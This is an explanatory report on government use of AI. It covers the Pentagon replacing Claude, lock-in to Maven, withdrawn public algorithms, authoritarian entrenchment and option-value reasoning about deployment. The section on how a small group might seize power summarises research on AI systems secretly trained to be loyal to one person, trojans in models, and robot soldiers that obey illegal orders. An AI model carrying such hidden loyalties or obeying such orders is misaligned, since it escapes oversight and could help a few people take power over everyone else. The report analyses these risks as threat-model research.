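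Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, though Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its systems.

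### How long it took to remove Claude

The department was unusually well placed to replace Claude. It had a presidential order, a large budget and rival companies eager for the work. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Engineers could replace the model inside Palantir's Maven Smart System while leaving the system in place.

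The department still missed its deadline, which fell around the end of August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). People familiar with the work contradicted him in October, telling the BBC that staff had been using Claude until the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The department then confirmed that it had stopped using Claude, nearly eight months after the order.

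Nobody has publicly explained the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play". The war with Iran is another possible cause. It began the day after Trump's order, and commanders may not have wanted to change tools while fighting. Testing also takes time. Before Claude's removal, the department and its cloud providers had to run security tests and evaluations on every new version, and presumably had to do the same for its replacements.

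It is not entirely clear whether all use has ended. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). But when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said only that it did not use it for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

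Michael says Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He was defending his own decision, and the department has published no comparison. According to Vincent, Michael also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, whoever was right in the dispute.

### Who has power over whom?

A supplier can restrict how a government uses a model, change it in a new version, raise the price or withdraw it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that even the possibility of withdrawal gives a supplier bargaining power once a military has built its work around one model. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

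According to the California ruling, that power is limited, because Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the department's systems. A government that holds its own copy can therefore keep using it while looking for a replacement, though it may miss later improvements. An agency that rents a model over the internet could suddenly lose access to it.

The government could threaten Anthropic's business with every defence contractor, and the company's lawyers estimated that Anthropic could lose billions of dollars in 2026. Seventeen former national security officials warned in a court filing that companies will stop setting safety limits if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a label (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

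Wei and Shu recommend designing military systems so that one model can easily replace another. This would help a government drop a faulty model quickly. But it would also make it easier to drop a supplier that refuses to allow a dangerous use. Replaceable models therefore protect the public only if someone else, such as a court or a legislature, sets limits on that use.

### Maven becomes an institution

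Maven would be much harder to remove than Claude. Google worked on the original Project Maven but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon carried on with other companies. Few other military systems depended on the project then.

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, the department's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. NATO bought a version in 2025. Some American allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, and staff use it to prepare one-page reports for their superiors. Once the older systems have closed, an order to stop using Maven would leave commanders with neither Maven nor the tools it replaced, and those allies would lose a channel they rely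 on.

Combining systems has advantages. A single platform might have carried the analyst's note about the school in Minab to the target database. The military kept using Maven after that strike, which may have been the right decision, since the error lay in an older database. But the more systems Maven replaces, the less practical it becomes to withdraw it rather than repair it, even if a future fault lies in Maven itself.

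### Three systems that governments withdrew

In 2020, governments in Britain and the Netherlands dropped three contested systems. England dropped its exam algorithm four days after the first results came out. The Covid-19 pandemic had closed schools, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm was a statistical formula, not machine learning, and it largely ignored the predictions for larger classes. It used the school's past results to decide how many pupils should get each grade, then gave out the grades in rank order. An outstanding pupil could therefore miss a top grade because earlier pupils at the school had done badly.

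Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. After protests, the government announced on 17 August that pupils could have the teacher's grade whenever it was higher.

Universities had given places to other applicants during those four days. The admissions service estimated that about 15,000 pupils who had lost their first choice now had the grades for it. Many got in after all, but some had to wait a year. The correction also inflated grades. The share of A-level entries graded A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%, and Ofqual did not return grading to roughly its earlier standard until 2023.

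From 2015 the British Home Office used a "streaming tool" to label visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. There is no public evidence that the tool used machine learning. Officers spent more time on red applications and refused more of them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove argued in a lawsuit that the tool created a feedback loop, because refusals made a nationality look riskier and so led to more red labels. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule, and did not accept the allegations.

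Officers had always made the final visa decisions, so they could continue without the tool's labels. But dropping the tool did not revoke any earlier refusal. Many people who had been refused a visa to visit Britain had no right to appeal and could only pay to apply again, which could not help someone who had already missed a parent's funeral.

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records such as those on work, benefits, tax and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in a few mostly poor neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. Because of this secrecy, the court also could not verify the government's claim that SyRI did not learn from data. The government did not appeal the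 ruling.

The ruling ended SyRI but did not settle how far agencies may combine people's records. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data-sharing between public bodies and private companies, which critics call "Super SyRI". Its supporters say it has stronger safeguards.

All three withdrawals were possible because people could still do the work without the software. The teachers' grades were already on file, visa officers were still deciding cases, and Dutch investigators had other ways to look for fraud. No other major service depended on the three systems. Robodebt was different because its planned savings depended on not paying staff to check each case.

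The Home Office could have stopped using its visa tool at any time, so lock-in does not explain why it lasted five years while the exam algorithm lasted four days. The exam results reached hundreds of thousands of British families on the same morning, and many of the parents could vote. Visa applicants received their refusals one at a time, often abroad, and most could not have known that software had labelled them red.

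## Could AI in state hands put political power beyond correction?

Public protest ended England's exam algorithm, and courts or legislators intervened in Robodebt, SyRI and the Horizon convictions. Each time, the correction came from people the responsible officials did not control. A government that controls the courts, elections and press can leave such errors in place, including those nobody has found yet, because the public has lost its means of correcting them.

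A Russian case shows that a court ruling has little effect when the government can ignore it. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police traced him within days, probably with facial recognition, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

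AI did not cause that situation, since the Russian government had weakened its courts and elections long before. But AI might help other governments create the same situation, or make it harder to reverse.

### Refusal by soldiers and officials

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds obstructed the soldiers, many of whom held back, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down about two and a half hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it attributed the decree's quick defeat to the public's resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. Armed robots built to follow the president's orders would have carried them out without that reluctance.

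Refusal does not always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. Refusal works best when many people refuse at once, or when one refusal alerts others. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency.

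### How a small group might seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. Most of the argument concerns systems that do not yet exist.

| Step | Present or future systems? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse | Present | The history of coups and disobeyed orders |
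| AI and robots become able to do those people's work | Future | Forecasts, on which experts disagree widely |
| Governments and armies replace people with them | Mostly future | Rivalry between states, lower costs, pressure in a crisis |
| The systems obey one leader, openly or secretly | Mostly future | Disputes over whose orders count; experiments with simple hidden aims |
| Alternatively, a few people have sole use of much better AI than everyone else | Future | A handful of companies already build the leading models |
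| The new rulers replace their own supporters too, so strikes and disobedience lose their force | Future | Follows from the earlier steps |

Military AI could become openly loyal to one leader without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots may then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Today, the human operators of military AI make such judgements, so an army that removed the operators would have to build that judgement into the machines.

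A hidden loyalty would need a deliberate plan. The head of an AI company could replace its engineers with obedient AI systems and order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would build the one after it, and eventually the software for military robots. In April 2025 Forethought judged that this was not yet practical, because models trained to deceive were easy to expose and the training took a lot of technical work. Engineers may be able to plant a "trojan", which changes a model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs, but a secretly loyal system would have to pursue its owner's interests flexibly in unforeseen situations.

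People with sole use of a far better AI could hack the army's systems or have automated factories build drones in secret, so they might not need to corrupt those systems beforehand. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units did not intervene.

The part of the argument closest to present technology concerns civilian administration. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A tax office that can audit 2,000 people a year cannot examine all 50,000 donors to an opposition party, but it might if cheap software read the files. Each audit could be lawful, and the abuse would lie in choosing only the opposition's donors. An elected leader could weaken opponents this way without staging a coup.

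Forethought calls the risk of a takeover "alarmingly high" but gives no probability. The later steps depend on choices that governments can still make. An army that kept human soldiers in charge of most of its weapons would block several routes to a takeover. The report also relies partly on contract terms, which it says a government cannot change on its own, but the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance by changing suppliers.

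### A slower loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how political power could move beyond correction without a conspiracy. They argue that states serve their citizens because citizens can vote and because states depend on their work, taxes and military service. This dependence may matter more than the votes, and it gives even dictators some reason to keep people educated and reasonably content.

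Suppose taxes on people's work supply 80% of a government's revenue. A strike that stops half of all work for a year would cost it 40% of that year's revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits grow until taxes on work supply only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. The government could absorb that loss and ignore the strikers, and it would have less reason to pay for their children's schools.

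AI could weaken the public's influence over the police and army too. If AI reduces the number of people who serve, fewer of those enforcing the government's orders will have relatives in the crowds they face. The law might also become too complicated for people to follow without AI, as software drafts and interprets more of it.

Oil states offer a partial comparison. Many governments that rely on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969. It already had strong courts, parties and a free press, and it went on taxing its people. This suggests that the effect of oil money on a country's institutions depends partly on what those institutions were like before the money arrived.

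Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would prevent poverty but might make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens, who once had some over it. They also doubt that the economy, culture and government would keep one another in check, since companies can use their wealth to influence both politicians and public opinion. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind rivals that did not.

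Almost none of this has happened yet. Workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, according to the same paper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were doing most of the work, governments would still need them.

If voters lost power gradually, they would have more time to respond than in a coup, but the loss might be harder to recognise because there would be no single day when voting stopped making a difference. Elections would continue, public services might improve and crime might fall.

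### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most direct evidence that AI already helps a government suppress unrest comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats, such as boycott threats, in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. They made the comparison by quarter and by prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings.

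Security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The increase was between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations when the economists counted only the unrest that local weather helped predict.

Finding out whether the purchases then reduced unrest was harder. Police buy the most software where they expect the most trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as though facial recognition caused protests. The study again used the weather, which can affect whether people turn out on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. A statistical program searched 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, for the combinations that best predicted local unrest.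 The economists then checked whether this "conducive weather" led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. In their main estimate:

effect of conducive weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × AI stock

Here "AI stock" is the number of standard deviations by which a prefecture's past purchases exceed the average. The effect is 0.918 in an average prefecture and 0.691, about a quarter less, in a prefecture one standard deviation above the average. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras without facial recognition did not effectively suppress unrest.

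The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. But two checks support the result. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools had no detectable effect on unrest, and neither did a prefecture's history of unrest, which might have led police to clamp down in other ways.

The software purchases were not random, however, and the weather measure includes unrest elsewhere in China. Police forces that had bought a lot of facial recognition may have reacted to national tension by detaining organisers early, which would produce the same pattern. The counts come from news reports, so some of the apparent drop could reflect less reporting. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities seldom censor news of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in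 sensitivity. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests.

The study also offers some evidence on whether AI replaces people who might refuse orders. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That is a small step towards the future Forethought describes, but people still made up the force.

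Repression and innovation seem to have reinforced each other. Companies that won a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest, and that their institutions tended to deteriorate at around the same time. That correlation does not establish that the technology caused the decline.

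None of this measures whether the Chinese government is more likely to survive. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after their data end, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police later tracked down some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the economy and the spread of the virus were also pushing it to do so.

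### Could it be permanent?

Governments with enormous surveillance systems have fallen. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces had prepared to stop them but held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that past regimes, however brutal, still relied on people, which limited how far they could go and how long they could last. East Germany's fall fits that reply well, because the Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition but the state lacked forces willing to shoot. Better surveillance alone would probably not have saved the regime. The example counts against the idea that today's cameras and software can make a regime permanent, but we can infer little from it about a state whose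 enforcers are machines.

Other states and rival agencies would also survive a coup and might resist it. But Forethought argues that very rapid AI progress could give one country a large enough lead that whoever seized power there could dominate other countries. That lead would have to be far larger than the 2% gap between American and Chinese systems that Abiri cites. Rival agencies are a stronger defence when they do not share software. If one company's model ran most of a country's weapons, a single hidden flaw could disable the units that would have resisted.

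Opponents can use AI as well. It can search leaked files, check official accounts and help a small party plan a campaign, so Forethought recommends giving all major parties access to strategic AI. But exposing an abuse doesn't remove the person responsible. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the opposition used ordinary software and thousands of volunteers to scan and publish more than 80% of the tally sheets from the voting machines, which showed that its candidate had won easily. Nicolás Maduro kept the army's support and began a new term in January 2025.

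Permanence is a much stronger claim than durability. Suppose a regime has a 3% chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting 50 years is:

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

If AI halved the yearly risk to 1.5%, that chance would more than double, to 47%. But the regime would still have only a 5% chance of lasting 200 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, through every succession, quarrel among its leaders, economic crisis and war, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500.

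Forethought suggests that AI could remove some of those dangers by replacing a ruler's allies and pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. That would require systems that keep the same goals through centuries of repairs and upgrades, and nobody has shown how to build them. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they describe "effectively irreversible", which is easier to defend than "permanent". If a regime lasted an extra fifty years, the loss would be irreversible for most of the adults who lived under it, even if their grandchildren were free.

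### Signs of entrenchment

Whether a welfare program or a camera network entrenches a government depends more on who controls the system and whether anyone can still stop it than on how powerful it is.

| What to check | Towards entrenchment | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Software carries out arrests or sanctions that staff used to be able to stop; those who object lose their jobs | Staff stop cases, and the agency investigates their reasons |
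| Command | One office can direct the whole system | Several officials from separate bodies must approve major uses |
| Targets | Function creep brings in journalists, judges, election officials or opposition donors | The agency keeps to the original legal purpose and publishes figures that show it |
| Inspection | Only the government of the day sees the records | Courts and legislators from rival parties can examine them |
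| Court rulings | The agency ignores an order or moves the work to another agency | The agency complies, including when it loses something it wanted |
| Response to protest | Purchases of surveillance rise after peaceful protests | Officials negotiate, or limit surveillance to violent suspects |
| Public revenue | Income from a few AI companies replaces taxes on people's work, while voting rights or civil liberties shrink | Citizens keep their power over the budget, wherever the money comes from |

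Most of these signs are ambiguous on their own. A police force may hire fewer officers to save money, and a government can buy cameras after a protest because somebody was hurt. Whether a government obeys a court order it dislikes is better evidence, because obeying means giving up something it wants. In the dispute over American tax records, for example, it would be a bad sign if ICE kept using the addresses after judges had told it to stop.

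A record with no refusals is especially hard to interpret, because it may mean either that nobody gave an improper order or that nobody dared to refuse one. An independent inspector could test this by sending a plainly unlawful instruction through the system, such as a request to list everyone who attended an opposition rally, and checking whether any person or program stopped it.

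## How much should irreversibility count in a decision to deploy?

An agency that fears irreversible harm from a system can postpone deployment until it knows more, but people then go without any good the system would have done in the meantime. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly in debates about forests and climate change, and their method helps to show when waiting is worthwhile.

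### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an analysis of whether to preserve wild land or develop it, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. If loggers clear an old redwood forest, nobody alive will see it grow back. If the official in charge leaves it standing, she can still allow logging later, when she knows more about what the forest is worth. *Option value* is the value of being able to make that better-informed decision later, and logging now destroys it. Deploying an AI system is like logging the forest if the system might do harm that cannot be undone.

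Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the choice in two periods. Let B₁(1) be the first-period benefit of going ahead at once, and B₁(0) the benefit of holding back. In the second period the benefit is B₂(1, θ) with the project and B₂(0, θ) without it, where θ stands for facts that nobody knows until that period begins. E means the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and max means the larger of two amounts. The choices are then worth:

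- going ahead now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- waiting and learning: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- waiting without learning: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

An official who learns θ can pick the better course in each possible case. An official who learns nothing has to pick one course for all of them, using the averages. The difference between these two kinds of waiting is the option value:

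E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} ≥ 0

The value of learning θ cannot be negative, because an official who learns it can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. The value is zero if the same course is best whatever θ turns out to be. Even an official who has no dislike of risk and cares only about average outcomes should give up something to keep the choice open.

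### A worked decision

Suppose a system will be worth +100 to the public with probability 0.7 and −150 with probability 0.3. If the agency deploys it with no way back, the expected value is:

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

A conventional cost-benefit analysis would compare 25 with zero, the value of never deploying, and approve the system. But the agency might be able to run a year-long trial that reveals the truth, and then deploy only a good system. Benefits that arrive a year late are worth less, so the agency multiplies them by a discount factor, here 0.9:

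0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0) = 63

Waiting a year and learning nothing would be worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. The information from the trial is therefore worth 63 − 22.5 = 40.5, which is the option value in this example.

The agency could also deploy at once but keep an exit, a way of withdrawing the system that limits the loss to 30:

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30 = 61

The trial is only slightly better than the exit, and modest changes in the assumptions reverse the ranking.

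| Course of action | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.8 | Discount factor 0.8, exit fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with no way back | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Deploy with an exit | 61 | 61 | 43 |
| Wait for the trial | 63 | 56 | 56 |
| Wait without learning | 22.5 | 20 | 20 |

At a discount factor of 0.8, the exit is better than the trial only if the exit works at least 86% of the time. An agency that has dismissed its experienced staff should not assume its exit will work that often.

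Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) argues that in such cases an agency should go ahead at once only if the expected value of doing so exceeds the value of learning plus the value of being able to postpone. Here the agency should not go ahead at once, because the expected value of doing so is 25, while learning is worth 40.5 and being able to postpone is worth 22.5, a total of 63.

Traeger also distinguishes this option value from the one used in finance, which measures how much better off the agency is than if it had to decide now or never (63 − 25 = 38 in the example). Fisher had argued that the two measures were equivalent, but they differ here. The financial measure is often more useful to an official because it is the amount of extra harm a year's delay could do before irreversible deployment became the better choice.

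Real agencies seldom have such numbers. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, there are few estimates even for the environment, and their results conflict. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 respondents valued the chance to learn for another year before deciding at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

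### When waiting is worthwhile

A trial is worth waiting for only if it can distinguish a good system from a bad one. If the trial in the example gave the right answer 90% of the time, waiting would be worth about 53 instead of 63, and deploying with an exit would be better. If it were right only 60% of the time, its information would be worth nothing, because the agency would do slightly better on average by deploying even after a bad result. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance that no research can resolve. A short pilot cannot justify a delay if the feared harm would take ten years to appear.

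The agency also has to be willing to act on the trial's result. Robodebt's pilot showed that many of the debts would probably be wrong, but managers went ahead anyway. In the worked example, an agency that will deploy whatever the trial shows does worse by holding one (22.5) than by skipping it (25). *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites a related warning from management research that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the company has a credible right to choose later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision still to make. A ministry's right to cancel its payments software fails that test if it has no other way to pay pensions.

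For waiting to be the better choice, the harm from delay must also be smaller than the value of what is learned. If the trial, or the year without the system, did harm worth more than 2, deploying with an exit would be better. Without an exit, waiting would remain better until the harm reached 38.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's basic case was an all-or-nothing choice, but an agency can deploy a system in one district first. Economists have disagreed about how often irreversibility still favours caution when the scale can vary, and *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it does more widely than most had recognised. The effect fails, however, when people are very reluctant to give up something now in return for more later. A family that cannot buy food this month may be in that position, and a better payments system next year would not make up for going hungry.

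### A lost option and a loss without substitute

"Irreversible" can be ambiguous. The legal scholar Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that even an afternoon of tennis is irreversible, because time runs one way. He thinks people who worry about irreversible damage usually mean one of two things. Economists mean a lost option, such as money that an investor can't get back. Writers on environmental ethics mean the loss of something unique, such as a species, that neither money nor another species can replace. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein extended the distinction to medicine and public health.

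Government AI causes some losses that money can reverse and others that it can't. A ministry that closes its old payments office loses the option of using it, but could rebuild the office with enough money. If a child spends five years in foster care because of a false accusation against her parents, no payment can replace what she loses.

Sunstein doesn't conclude that losses with no substitute are infinitely bad. Parents accept some risks to their children, and governments decide how much to spend on saving a species. An official can't work out how much to spend on preventing a loss just from knowing that it has no substitute, but that is a reason not to treat it as another cost that large enough savings will cover.

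Keeping the two meanings apart also prevents double counting. If the agency's figure of 150 already includes the full harm of the deaths a bad system might cause, the agency should not raise it on the grounds that death is final and call the increase option value. The OECD stresses that option value is not an additional component of what a thing is worth. It appears when the agency compares deploying now with waiting. Undercounting is probably more common. An analyst who assumed that refunds would repair the harm from Robodebt would have left out the illness, broken marriages and lost homes, and calculating option value could not have corrected that omission.

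### Precautionary principles

Officials often have no reliable probabilities, and some laws and treaties require them to act anyway. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a mild form of the *precautionary principle*. Stronger forms put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the risk.

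In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed two narrower principles. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case, because people tend to underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm, and because sometimes nobody can estimate its probability. Irreversibility alone is not enough to justify applying either principle, since even trivial losses, such as that of a wisdom tooth, can be irreversible.

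Sunstein finds a similar idea in American court decisions. In 1989 Judge Stephen Breyer considered when a court should halt a project whose environmental effects officials had not properly assessed. He argued that officials are less willing to abandon a project once it is nearly complete, so a late assessment may change nothing. The same could happen to a police force that buys software and trains 500 officers to use it before assessing its effects. Halting the work keeps the choice open until the assessment is done. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 1987 that judges may not presume irreparable harm in environmental cases and must weigh the harm that a halt would do.

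An article on the legal and security site Lawfare recommends a stricter rule for AI, *maximin*, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome is −150 for deploying with no way back, −30 for deploying with an exit and 0 for a reliable trial, so under maximin the choice is the trial. The choice would be the same even if the chance of a bad system were one in a million, because maximin ignores probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, thought it suited only unusual situations in which nobody has reliable probabilities, little is lost by being cautious, and the worst outcomes are intolerable. Few government decisions meet all three conditions.

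Maximin gives no clear answer when deploying a system and not deploying it could both end in disaster. A new missile-warning program might report an attack that isn't happening, while the old one might mistake sunlight for a launch, as the Soviet system did in 1983. The strong precautionary principle would forbid both introducing the new program and keeping the old one.

Governments are also better off giving up some options than keeping every one open. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving them up "precommitment value", and his example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A promise never to let software launch nuclear weapons reassures a rival only if leaders can't easily abandon it in a crisis.

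### When a few disasters dominate the total

Losses are *heavy-tailed* when a few extreme cases make up much of the total, as is often true of war deaths and financial losses. Human height is not heavy-tailed, because one very tall person hardly changes the average of a crowd. When losses are heavy-tailed, the average of past cases can mislead even a careful official.

Suppose that every incident costs at least $1 million, and that the chance of one costing more than $*x* million is *x*^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is greater than 1, the average cost is α ÷ (α − 1) million dollars.

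| α | Chance that an incident costs over $100 million | Average cost of an incident | Share of total cost from incidents over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.5 million | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $3 million | 10% |
| 1.1 | About 6 in 1,000 | $11 million | 63% |

With only a few dozen incidents on record, an agency would struggle to tell whether α was 1.5 or 1.1, yet the average cost is nearly four times as high at 1.1. If α is 1.1, a record of 100 incidents has a better than even chance of containing none above $100 million. The average in such a record would typically be about $4 million, when the true average is $11 million. If α is 1 or less, the mathematical average is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, such as a country's population, but the average then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

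A heavy tail can change which course is best. In the worked example, suppose that one bad system in ten costs 1,500 instead of 150. This outcome has a probability of only 3%, but deploying with no way back now has a negative value:

0.7 × 100 − 0.27 × 150 − 0.03 × 1,500 = −15.5

If the trial detects ordinary bad systems but misses these extreme ones, as trials often will, waiting is worth much less than before:

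0.9 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.03 × 1,500) = 22.5

An exit that still limited every loss to 30 would keep its value of 61. When rare disasters account for most of the losses, a reliable limit on the damage can be worth far more than a better estimate of the average loss. But the limit has to hold in the extreme cases, and an exit can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a missile strike on an occupied building.

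### What delay costs

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, even when it looks like the cautious choice. Sunstein observes that climate policy involves "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, while gases released during a delay may stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Some economists have used option value to argue for acting sooner, and others to argue for waiting.

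Suppose a benefits office takes twelve weeks to decide a claim, and 20 of every 10,000 claimants lose their homes while they wait. New software would decide every claim in a day, but it would wrongly refuse some people, and 10 of every 10,000 claimants would lose their homes as a result. If the office spends a year testing the software while it handles 10,000 claims the old way, 20 claimants will lose their homes, twice as many as if it had deployed the software at once. An official who counts only the software's errors would miss this harm and wrongly conclude that the delay is safe.

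The office could do better than either option by letting the software approve claims but leaving every refusal to staff. If the software approved 80% of claims, and the other claimants faced the usual wait and risk, about 4 households would lose their homes instead of 20 or 10. The software would also approve some claims wrongly, but the main loss would be money, as long as the office did not later demand repayment from people who had spent the payments in good faith.

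In defence, the usual argument against delay is that an adversary will get ahead. This can be a good argument, since a city under missile attack may lose people every week it lacks a working air defence, and an army that tests for too long could lose a war. But it depends on how much the delay raises the chance of defeat. Suppose another year of testing would prevent 200 wrongful deaths from targeting software, and defeat in a war would kill 100,000 people. If the delay raised the chance of defeat by one percentage point, it would cause 1,000 deaths on average, and the army should not wait. With an increase of a tenth of a point, the average would be 100 deaths, and the army should wait. No general can estimate the chance of defeat that precisely, so the decision depends largely on who supplies the estimate.

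It helps to ask what a particular delay would concede to the enemy. Delaying the strike on the school in Minab by a day would have conceded little or nothing.

Irreversibility can also matter more in one part of a system than in another. If the Maven software wrongly proposes a target and nobody notices, people may die, whereas a false alarm from its newer function for finding outdated intelligence only wastes some of analysts' time. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be slow to deploy software that proposes targets and quick to deploy software that flags problems with them, as long as staff don't take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound.

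### When other people bear the risk

The worked example treats the public as if it were one person who might gain 100 or lose 150. That roughly describes a patient deciding on an operation, who bears the risk and gets the benefit. With government AI, the risk and the benefit often fall on different people. Taxpayers may save money from a fraud-detection program while people it wrongly accuses lose their homes. Faster targeting may protect an army's own soldiers while endangering families in another country who have no vote on its use.

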